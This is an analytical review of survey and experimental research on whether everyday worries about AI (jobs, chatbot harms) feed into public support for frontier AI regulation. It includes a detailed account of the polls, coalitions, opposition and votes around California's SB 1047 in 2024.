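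The researchers built a separate network for respondents who saw AI as a risk, including those who saw it as both a risk and an opportunity. These respondents had explained their answers in their own words, and the researchers grouped the reasons into five themes: jobs, loss of control, misuse and weak regulation, data and misinformation, and effects on society. All five themes were closely connected, with jobs at the center.

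A link in the network can be positive or negative, so a link between jobs and loss of control does not show that the same people mention both. If most people gave only one reason, mentioning jobs would make them less likely to mention loss of control, and the network would still connect the two. Cremaschi and colleagues report how strong the links between themes are, but not whether they are positive or negative. The links were modest, and no other theme accounted for more than about 11% of the variation in who mentioned jobs, on the researchers' measure. On the same measure, none of the five themes helped to explain support for legal requirements. Voting intentions and views on the EU's rules explained far more.

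The April 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities suggests that people's overall view of AI is more consistently linked to support for regulation than any particular fear. People were more likely to support a pause on some AI research if they worried about AI in daily life, expected it to do more harm than good, or thought it was likely to cause extinction. Only the expected balance of good and harm was reliably associated with support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The associations with worry and belief in extinction were in the same direction but too weak to be certain. "More harm than good" can cover anything from spam to extinction, so this result doesn't show which harms people had in mind.

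### Whether to regulate, and how strictly

The largest of these studies is the experiment that Lundgren and Tallberg published in July 2026. They ran it in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Each person compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals, three each for the workplace, policing and war. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

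People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed for safety, and about 17 points more likely in the US. Putting governments in charge or making the rules international added only about 3 points each across the seven countries. The preference for safety was almost as strong for AI in the workplace as for AI in war, which again suggests that people apply a similar attitude to very different uses of AI.

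Before seeing the proposals, respondents had said whether they thought AI was more of an opportunity or a risk to society. Those who saw a risk had a considerably stronger preference for rules that protect safety. They differed much less from other respondents on who should write the rules and at what level.

The same pattern held for personal grievances. People who expected AI to affect them badly at work more strongly preferred workplace safety rules, and the results for policing and war were equivalent. But each comparison stayed within one area. Evidence of spillover would come from checking whether people who fear AI at work also want stricter rules for AI in war. The survey data would allow this comparison, since everyone answered questions about all three areas.

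Perceived risk correlated only weakly (0.11) with agreeing that "AI requires regulation", compared with correlations of 0.60 and above for slowdowns and bans in the survey by Bullock and colleagues. The correlation was weak partly because people who saw AI mainly as an opportunity were slightly keener on regulation than people in the middle. The two surveys also differ in country, year and wording. But distrust may separate supporters from opponents more when the policy is strict, because AI enthusiasts can easily agree that AI needs some regulation, though few would vote to ban its most advanced forms.

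Frontier regulation falls somewhere between these extremes. Safety testing sounds moderate, and the 2026 polls found that more than 8 in 10 Americans support it, so distrust can't be raising support by much. Distrust could matter more for powers that people disagree about, such as blocking the release of a risky model.

In the seven-country survey, neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms was significantly associated with general support for regulation. But people who trusted their government preferred government rules more strongly, while those who trusted technology firms preferred them less strongly. People who distrust both may agree that AI needs rules but disagree with a given plan for making them.

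### Following the same people over time

All these studies surveyed each person only once. Panel data, collected by surveying the same people repeatedly, would show whether a person's support for frontier rules rises along with their distrust. A stable trait such as caution may make some people both more distrustful and more supportive of rules than others, but it can't create the link when each person is compared with their own earlier answers. A third survey would help show whether distrust or support rose first.

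Some small studies have followed people's views on AI over time, though they weren't designed to test spillover. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) tracked 114 people for more than a year. Participants reported growing dependence on AI, while their positive and negative attitudes toward it both weakened. If that happened more widely, distrust of everyday AI could fade as people got used to the technology, and any support for regulation based on that distrust might fade too.

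*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard University. Their average estimate of the existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and they became more likely to call it a global priority. The audience had chosen to attend and was already very worried. The study shows that opinions can change after a direct discussion of catastrophe, but it provides no evidence on whether bad experiences with chatbots would do the same.

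A better panel study need not be expensive, because Pew and YouGov already maintain large panels and could ask the same members the same questions about chatbots, jobs and frontier AI rules twice. Even then, news such as the warnings of September 2026 could raise distrust of AI companies and fear of catastrophe in the same week, so the study might not show whether one led to the other.

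## Experiments: whether one worry about AI strengthens or displaces another

An experiment can control for confounders such as caution. If researchers randomly assign people to read about a harmful chatbot, a large enough difference between readers and non-readers in support for frontier rules can be attributed to the story. No published experiment appears to show people everyday harms from AI and then measure their support for frontier regulation. The closest ones test the effect in the opposite direction or measure a different outcome.

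### The finite pool of worry

The psychological case for crowding out rests on the "finite pool of worry", the idea that people can only worry so much, so when one danger worries them more, others worry them less. Weber (2010), in *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?*, describes an experiment in which farmers in Argentina rated their worry about politics, the climate, the cost of supplies and crop prices from 0 to 10. A second scenario kept the same planting decisions but added a forecast of bad weather. Worry about the climate rose and worry about politics fell, although nothing about politics had changed. Weber mentions no comparison group that answered twice without the forecast, so some of the drop could have come from answering a second time.

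The 2008 financial crisis seemed to have a similar effect. Weber notes that the share of Americans who called climate change a very serious problem fell from 47% in April 2008 to 35% in October 2009. Grist (2010) reported that as unemployment rose in a California county, fewer residents named the environment as the most important policy issue. But that question allows only one answer, so someone who switches from the environment to jobs may worry about the environment as much as before.

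COVID-19 provided a tougher test, because it gave almost everyone a serious new worry within weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, they found no significant change in how serious people thought climate change was. The fourth measure, how serious they thought it was for their own families, fell by only 0.10 points on a five-point scale. But attention to climate change fell sharply on Twitter, where the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" dropped by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months.

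Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split between attention and worry in the US, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it less. The researchers, who included Weber, concluded that attention may be finite but that there is limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. Other research is mixed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of stress among young people, cites evidence that climate worry falls during armed conflicts.

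If AI follows the same pattern, a chatbot scandal could leave people as worried about bioweapons as before but still take up the news coverage and committee time that a frontier bill needs.

Weber also describes a "single action bias" that could reduce support for frontier regulation even if worry were unlimited. People who take one step against a danger tend to stop there, perhaps because that step relieves their worry. For example, farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or buy crop insurance. Similarly, voters who see their state pass an age limit for chatbots might feel that the state has dealt with AI. But the farmers were managing their own risks, and voters judging a legislature may behave differently.

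### Warnings of catastrophe and concern about present harms

Some critics of AI safety campaigns argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

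Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions, and others read none. One group's headlines presented AI as a catastrophic threat, another's covered its immediate harms to society, and a third's covered its benefits. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

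The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and corrected for the number of tests, since some would otherwise look significant by chance. An asterisk marks results that were still significant at the 5% level after this correction.

| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
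|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in every hundred moving up one point while everyone else stayed the same, so the headlines had a modest effect. In June, participants also rated capability on a ten-point scale, but neither the rise for catastrophe (0.31) nor the rise for present harms (0.14) was statistically significant after the correction.

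Only the 0.42-point drop in May looks like distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. In February, reading about catastrophe also made people think AI more capable of causing present harms. That increase was about two-thirds as large as the effect on their beliefs about catastrophe. It may be a sign that one worry about AI strengthens another, but the evidence was weaker in June. The comparison group read nothing, so some of the effect could have come from reading anything about AI.

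Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe, regardless of what they had read. Their answers about the two kinds of risk also formed separate statistical clusters. This counts against the idea that people have only one overall feeling about AI, although the clusters could still be related.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a forum post, concludes from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes says more cautiously in a University of Zurich press release that talking about long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones. The survey asked everyone directly about present harms, so it could detect whether people became less worried about them but not whether they paid less attention to them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also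 notes that the findings leave open what happens to funding, political agendas and regulators' attention.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the experiments while urging campaigners to start with what people already care about. The experiments suggest that campaigners can bring up extinction without making people care less about jobs. Spillover would run in the other direction, from concern about everyday harms to support for frontier rules, and the experiments don't show that talking about jobs makes anyone care more about extinction.

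Hoes and Gilardi collected some data that could help. One of their groups read headlines only about present harms, and the May survey asked about support for AI governance. Their article doesn't report how those headlines affected that support, but the data are public, so another researcher could check. Even if the headlines clearly increased support for AI governance in general, that support may not extend to frontier rules.

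### From job losses to support for regulation

Among experiments that start from an everyday worry about AI, the closest to this question is about work. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a three-paragraph statement by a fictional politician who warned that automation and AI would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or nothing. Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue.

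Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation or AI. Reading the pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points. The statement affected concern about job losses mainly among people who had been optimistic about AI. Warnings about job losses may therefore change few minds among people who already resent AI.

Wanting politicians to act didn't clearly lead to wanting any particular law. Respondents could choose from nine policies, including stronger regulation of AI and social media, and breaking up big technology companies. Support for these two policies rose slightly, and by similar amounts, after every statement, including the one that praised AI. Simply reading about the subject may have raised support, whether or not the statement expressed a grievance.

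The pessimistic statement also did not make people more willing to sign a petition, while the other two statements made them about three points less willing. About 43% of all respondents said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 participants again about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy preferences. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government in the meantime could have obscured a small effect.

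A more personal threat may have a stronger effect. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and others (2025), who showed workers videos of language models doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. This is closer to spillover, because the effect was specific to technology. But a worker who wants AI regulated after watching it do part of their job may want limits on layoffs, which testing models for bioweapons risks would not provide.

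Support for policy can also change without any rise in worry. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK. Using generative AI improved participants' opinion of the technology and didn't make them feel more at risk, yet it increased their support for progressive social policy. A test of spillover should therefore check that the story about everyday AI raised distrust before attributing any extra support to that distrust.

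### Which messages people choose

Campaigners often just want to know what to say. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. In each, they saw four messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

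Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. The three messages about children scored about equally well, whereas one poorly received message about a chatbot therapist lowered the average for mental health. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Weapons of mass destruction came third, ahead of inequality and mental health. SB 53 includes AI help with such weapons among the dangers it defines as catastrophic. The test therefore suggests that human extinction is a poor slogan, but other catastrophic risks may not be. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that global security concerns raised the score for weapons. The theme appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

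This method forces people to choose between messages they might otherwise all rate highly, which helps separate them. But it produces only a ranking, so one theme would come first even if none of the 18 messages moved people. The survey had no control group that saw no messages, didn't require anyone to sign or write anything, and didn't measure support for frontier rules. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, often thinking it was up to them to retrain.

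People also express more concern about existential risk when they don't have to choose between it and other risks. In the same team's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls, including that survey, about 60% are concerned about losing control of AI. People seem to worry about these dangers at similar rates but find some of them more motivating.

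Trippenbach and colleagues cite three findings from psychology to explain why extinction messages fail. People push away reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with things they can't relate to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has directly tested these explanations for AI. Hoes and Gilardi found that catastrophic headlines made people take the danger more seriously, which is a reason for caution about these explanations.

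Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction warnings, then rose in August 2025 with news of Adam Raine's suicide. The timing supports the claim that a concrete tragedy can make people curious about regulation. But people searching that month may have wanted to know about chatbots and children rather than frontier AI, and they didn't necessarily support regulation.

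The rest of their case for spillover is inference, since none of these data show how legislators would respond to campaigns about jobs and children. Trippenbach and colleagues say campaigners would have to deliberately link everyday harms to broader reforms, and such campaigns could provoke the industry to dismiss AI risk as a moral panic. The single action bias is another reason to doubt that one law will lead to the next.

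The researchers' best candidates for making the link are a group they call World Guardians, about 31 million people across the five countries. Members worry about job losses, deepfakes and AI decisions in warfare, and 60% think there is too little regulation of AI. But the researchers chose this group from 20 partly because its members were concerned about AI and politically active. Campaigners can use this result to decide whom to approach, but it doesn't show that any of these worries caused another.

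### An hour about extinction at Harvard

Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" makes people defensive. The phrase is the title of a book co-written by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about extinction from AI. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the book's argument. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares then wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

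As well as raising the average estimate of the risk, the event increased the share who strongly agreed that reducing it should be a global priority from 73% to 85%. Most people's estimates didn't change. Of the 35 who gave a different answer afterward, 29 went up and six went down. The change depended on what people already knew:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
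|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers may have had more to learn, which would be encouraging for anyone hoping to explain catastrophic risk to the wider public. But the newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and 93% of respondents agreed before the event that extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll with the same wording. The experts' decline comes from only two people.

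About 180 people attended, but only 89 completed both surveys. The study had no control group, such as people who attended a talk on something else, so it can't separate the effect of the argument from that of answering the same questions twice in one evening. People may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Without a later survey, nobody knows whether the change lasted.

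Even so, the event suggests that a long argument about extinction doesn't have to put people off, at least when they came to hear it.

### What a direct test would look like

A direct test would assign participants at random to read one of five news stories of similar length:

1. A chatbot made by a frontier developer harms a teenager.
2. The same story, with an added paragraph explaining that the company is also building models that could help someone make a biological weapon.
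3. A company that doesn't build frontier AI uses software that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits.
4. A faulty car injures a teenager after the manufacturer ignored warnings.
5. A neutral story about an AI product.

The car story is a control, because upsetting news can make people think unrelated dangers are more common. If it raised support for frontier rules as much as the chatbot story did, the cause would be general alarm or anger at companies, not distrust of AI. Comparing the first and third stories would show whether the grievance has to involve a frontier developer. The second story would test whether campaigners have to make the link themselves, as Trippenbach and colleagues believe. Because that story also contains a warning of catastrophe, a sixth group would need to read the warning without the story about the teenager.

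Participants would then say how much they distrust AI and whether they support specific frontier rules, such as testing models for bioweapons risks or letting the government block a release. The questions shouldn't mention children or chatbots, since the wording could affect the answers, as it did in the competing polls on SB 1047. Most Americans already support safety testing, so asking about stricter or more costly rules would leave more room for support to increase. Participants would also answer a question about airline safety rules for comparison.

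To detect crowding out, the survey would also have to make participants choose which issues get attention, because the chatbot story might raise support for a frontier bill and still lower its priority. Researchers could ask which of several bills the legislature should take up first, or let participants choose what to read next from a list of articles. To measure action, they could let participants divide a small bonus among a children's safety group, a group campaigning for frontier rules and themselves.

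The sample would have to be large. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a set of experiments on making distant policy risks feel close, aimed for 300 people per group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. Spillover could easily be smaller than that. If 80% of people already support a rule, having the same chance of detecting a rise to 83% requires about 2,600 people per group, or nearly 16,000 for six groups.

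The researchers should survey everyone again after a month or two, since the effects that Battiston and colleagues found had disappeared by then. An online experiment could still underestimate spillover, because participants read a single story, whereas people may hear about a real scandal for months from friends, politicians and the news. It could also overestimate spillover, because participants have to read the story and hear no reply from the industry. Repeating the stories over several weeks and showing some participants the industry's objections would help with both problems.

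## California's SB 1047: the competing polls and the fight over the bill

The 2024 fight over California's SB 1047 had a real frontier AI law at stake, unlike online experiments that test how a story changes people's answers. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In between, pollsters asked about it at least nine times. Unions, actors and parents' groups campaigned for it, while much of the technology industry opposed it. Nobody can say how the fight would have gone if people had trusted AI more, but the polls, letters and votes show who took part, what reasons they gave and how far the bill got.

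### What the bill required

SB 1047 would have regulated very few companies. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power to train. It also covered versions of these models that were fine-tuned (trained further) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, noted in June that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of 10^26 operations.

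The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other similarly grave harms. A deepfake, a lost job or a teenager's suicide would not have counted.

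Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol that included tests for critical harm. Before release, it would have had to assess the danger and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

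The largest fines applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that comes to $10 million or $30 million.

### Support from 28% to 80%

In California, a bill's sponsors can be outside groups that promote it, and two of SB 1047's sponsors paid for polls. The American Prospect reported that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns on economic justice, commissioned a national poll, YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024).

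The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favors regulation, polled Californians in July and again in early August. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) contains the July questions, and AIPI's *Poll* reports the August results. On the other side, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a survey by the firm Bold Decision, which Rosenblatt (2024) summarized in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*.

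The pollsters behind two September polls had less of a stake in the answer. AIPI wrote one with a critic of the bill (*2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*). Researchers at three California universities asked about the bill in an election survey (USC's *State poll*, 2024).

| Poll | Dates (2024) | Sample | What the question described | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
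| David Binder Research, for a sponsor | May 18–22 | 800 likely California voters | Safety tests and possible catastrophes, with no opposing argument | 77% | Not given |
| AIPI, July | July 9 | 1,000 California voters | Tests and liability, with arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI, August | August 4–5 | 1,000 California voters | Tests and liability for catastrophic harm | 65% | 25% |
| Rosenblatt, promoted by the Chamber of Commerce | August 9–12 | 1,005 likely California voters | Fines on startups and companies leaving the state | 28% | 46% |
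| YouGov, for a sponsor | September 11–13 | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Almost the same text as in May | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI with a critic | September 13–14 | 1,018 likely California voters | The bill's main provisions, with arguments both sides had agreed on | 62% | 25% |
| USC and two other universities | September 12–25 | 1,685 likely California voters | Safety measures for developers of advanced models | 57% | 15% |

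The American Prospect also reported a further AIPI poll in late August, with 70% support.

### How the wording produced the results

David Binder Research told voters the bill would require companies to test the next generation of the most powerful AI systems before releasing them. If a system could crash the financial system, shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". The description mentioned no costs or opponents. Few people would object to reasonable safeguards against biological weapons, so 77% support is closer to a ceiling than to a forecast of a referendum result.

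Four months later, YouGov gave voters across the country nearly the same description and found similar support (78%). It then asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, without offering "not sure" as an answer, and 80% said he should sign it. The sponsor put that figure in its headline, but support was only two points higher than on the first question, while opposition was eight points higher, at 20%. Most undecided voters apparently chose rejection when they had to pick a side.

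AIPI's July question included supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' warnings about red tape, departing companies and harm to small developers. Support was 18 points lower than in Binder's poll, probably in large part because voters heard reasons to oppose the bill. The question also included opponents' accusation that supporters were "fear mongering", which may have made opponents sound less reasonable than those warnings alone would have.

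The rise from 59% to 65% in August may be due to chance, since each poll had a margin of error of about five points. Support for particular provisions rose more. Support for liability for catastrophic harm rose from 70% in July to 80% in August, and support for shutdown capabilities and safety measures rose about as much. Because these increases were so similar, a change in the sample or the answer choices is a more likely cause than four weeks of news.

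Bold Decision began persuading respondents before it mentioned the bill. They first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs, and said how important it was for the state to lead the industry. They then read that SB 1047 would create an agency to determine how companies could develop AI, that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars if they didn't carry out orders from "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave. The question didn't mention safety tests or catastrophes. Even so, only 46% opposed the bill, and 26% were neutral.

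The Chamber told The American Prospect that the question drew on the bill's own language about penalties. Fines could have reached tens of millions of dollars, and the bill at the time did create a new state division. But a company that spends over $100 million training a single model is not a small startup. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) calls the claim that the bill applied directly to startups potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of it. Startups did have an indirect reason to worry, because many build on models that large companies release for free, and those companies might have shared less if they feared liability. Bold Decision didn't include that argument in its question.

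Wording also changed which government people wanted to act. Bold Decision found that voters preferred federal to state policy on AI by 51% to 25%. In AIPI's joint poll, 47% said California should take the lead if Congress did not act, and 34% wanted to leave regulation to the federal government. A voter could hold both views, preferring a federal law but wanting a state law until Congress passes one.

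### What the joint poll settled

AIPI partnered with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was skeptical of regulating AI. Together they wrote a question that named the bill and listed its safety protocols, audits, new board and lawsuits by the attorney general. They wrote that opponents feared the bill would concentrate power in the industry and harm open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify), which helps researchers make AI safer, and that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons. In the poll, 62% of voters supported the bill, as did 53% of Republicans.

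This largely answers the complaint that AIPI got its majorities by writing the questions on its own. Ball had good reason to insist on strong objections to the bill, and most voters still backed it. In the universities' poll, supporters also outnumbered opponents by almost four to one, although 28% took neither side.

The joint poll also showed that support was soft. After the same voters read further arguments from both sides, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. Opponents argued, among other things, that lawmakers should focus on current harms. Voters saw that argument alongside others, so its effect is unknown, but the full set didn't persuade most of them that the bill was a distraction.

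Support fell to 48%, with 33% siding with opponents, when the poll named people and organizations on each side. The supporters included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the Service Employees International Union (SEIU). The opponents included Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the US House. Agreement with supporters fell from 61% to 50% among Democrats but hardly changed among Republicans (46% and 47%). Pelosi's name may explain the difference, but the arguments changed along with the names, and voters weren't randomly assigned to different versions, so the poll can't separate the effect of the names from that of the arguments.

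### Opinions about an unfamiliar bill

In Bold Decision's survey, 87% of voters had heard at least some news about AI, but probably few had read about SB 1047 in detail. Every pollster had to describe the bill before asking about it.

The answers in AIPI's July poll were tentative. After reading about the bill, 22% weren't sure whether they supported it. Later in the survey, 38% weren't sure how their representatives should vote on it, and 34% weren't sure whether Newsom should sign it. Many people seem to have liked the idea without being confident that it should become law. Yet 60% called the bill just right, rather than too aggressive or not aggressive enough, though they had read only a short summary and can't have been endorsing a particular computing threshold or schedule of fines.

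In August, AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, nevertheless called the results an "undeniable public mandate" for the bill as it stood. The polls support only the weaker conclusion that most Californians wanted someone to make AI companies test their most powerful systems. A year later, Carnegie California (2025) surveyed 1,601 adults in the state and found similar results, with majorities in favor of putting safety ahead of innovation and requiring tests of the most advanced systems.

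### Looking for distrust in the polls

Binder found that 66% of voters distrusted technology companies to focus enough on safety when developing AI, while 25% trusted them. In Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), Teri Olle, who directs one of the sponsoring groups, says that most of the public doesn't trust "Big Tech" to regulate itself and wants guardrails. Binder's summary doesn't show whether the voters who distrusted the companies were the ones who supported the bill, although it is natural to connect the two.

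The totals are consistent with 65% of distrustful voters and all other voters supporting the proposal, which would mean that distrustful voters supported it less. Binder's question was also about companies and safety, and a voter could distrust OpenAI to test for bioweapons risks while being happy with ChatGPT.

For the July poll, the Future of Life Institute published results by age, gender, race, education, party and work in the technology industry, but not by worry about AI or use of it. People who worked in technology supported the bill by 64% to 17%, compared with 58% to 20% among everyone else. The sample of 1,000 probably included few technology workers, so the difference may mean little. Still, these results don't suggest that support came mainly from outsiders who resented the industry.

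General dislike of AI can't explain most of the support either. Bold Decision asked voters for their overall view of AI before mentioning jobs or fines, and 33% were positive and 26% negative. If the negative share was the same in the universities' sample, where 57% backed the bill, more than half of the bill's supporters must have had a neutral or positive view of AI, or no view at all.

A September survey of 902 Latino voters in the state gives a similar result for fears about jobs. Governing's *What Do California Latinos Think About AI?* reports that 44% called AI a bad idea that would take people's jobs, and 56% called it just a new tool. According to Economic Security Project Action, 75% supported SB 1047, so at least 31% must have backed the bill while seeing AI as just a new tool. Worry about jobs may have increased support, but many people supported the bill without it.

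### Who backed the bill, and why

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047. Their statement on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), lists a much wider coalition. It includes unions of service, food, iron and screen workers, the National Organization for Women (NOW), the Latino Community Foundation, more than 180 artists and over 120 employees of frontier AI companies. It also includes "77% of California voters", based only on answers to Binder's poll question.

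Several of these groups had everyday grievances about AI. The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) describes letters to the governor from three of them. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, wrote about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but also about deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses, which its members had already experienced. NOW argued that the dangers experts described would disproportionately harm women and other vulnerable groups. Fund Her, a political committee that helps elect progressive women, warned that it would be too late to impose guardrails once AI could think independently.

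Supporters of the bill repeatedly brought up social media. Fund Her's president said it had harmed children and that the harm was difficult to reverse. ParentsTogether Action (2024), a parents' group, told Newsom that families were "always playing catch up" with threats such as social media and gun violence, and that this was a rare chance to act early. In his statement to the Assembly committee, Wiener cited lessons from a decade of unchecked new technology. In KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, supporters mentioned the industry's record on privacy and hate speech.

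These groups argued that the law was needed to prevent catastrophes, and they cited past harms as a reason not to leave safety to the companies. This fits the idea that distrust of everyday AI becomes support for frontier regulation through distrust of the companies, much of which predates chatbots, rather than distrust of AI itself. But the letters are weak evidence of motive, because anyone asking a governor to sign a bill about catastrophes will write about catastrophes. NOW's president, Christian Nunes, was more revealing in an interview with The Verge, describing the bill as part of a broader effort to hold Big Tech accountable.

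SAG-AFTRA stayed out of the debate while SB 1047 was in the legislature and wrote to Newsom only on September 9, so it didn't help pass the bill, though it may have made a veto politically harder. One of the union's top priorities that year was AB 2602, a bill on digital replicas of performers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024).

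In mid-September, Newsom signed AB 2602 and a related bill on replicas at the union's headquarters. A group of Hollywood figures, many of them union members, then thanked him for both and urged him to sign SB 1047 as well. Their letter argued that grave threats from AI were no longer science fiction, Government Technology reported. This is good evidence against the idea that groups lose interest once their own grievance is settled, although signing a letter takes little effort.

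### Who opposed it

Google, Meta and OpenAI each wrote against the bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* describes how Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, set up a website with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives. The startup incubator Y Combinator hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom. These opponents mainly argued that the bill would drive companies out of California, help China and damage open-source AI. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), the long letters from Meta, Microsoft and Google barely mentioned the bill's whistleblower protections.

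Some opponents used everyday harms as an argument against the bill. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and AI investor, told KQED that it regulated hypothetical risks rather than the concrete risks of actual applications. In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, compared the bill to *The Terminator* and urged lawmakers to focus on real harms. Both opponents used crowding out as a campaign tactic by presenting laws on present harms and laws on future harms as alternatives.

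Prominent Democrats also opposed the bill. Eight members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto it, and Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". The American Prospect calculated that three of the eight had received a total of $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies and investors, other software firms, and the firms' employees. All three represented parts of Silicon Valley and would have heard from the industry anyway, so the donations alone don't explain their position.

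### Votes and amendments

The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on May 21, as Plural Policy's *SB 1047* (2024) records. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the changes the next day by 30 to 9. David Binder Research was still interviewing voters for the first of the polls when the Senate voted in May, so no published poll on the bill could have persuaded senators at that point.

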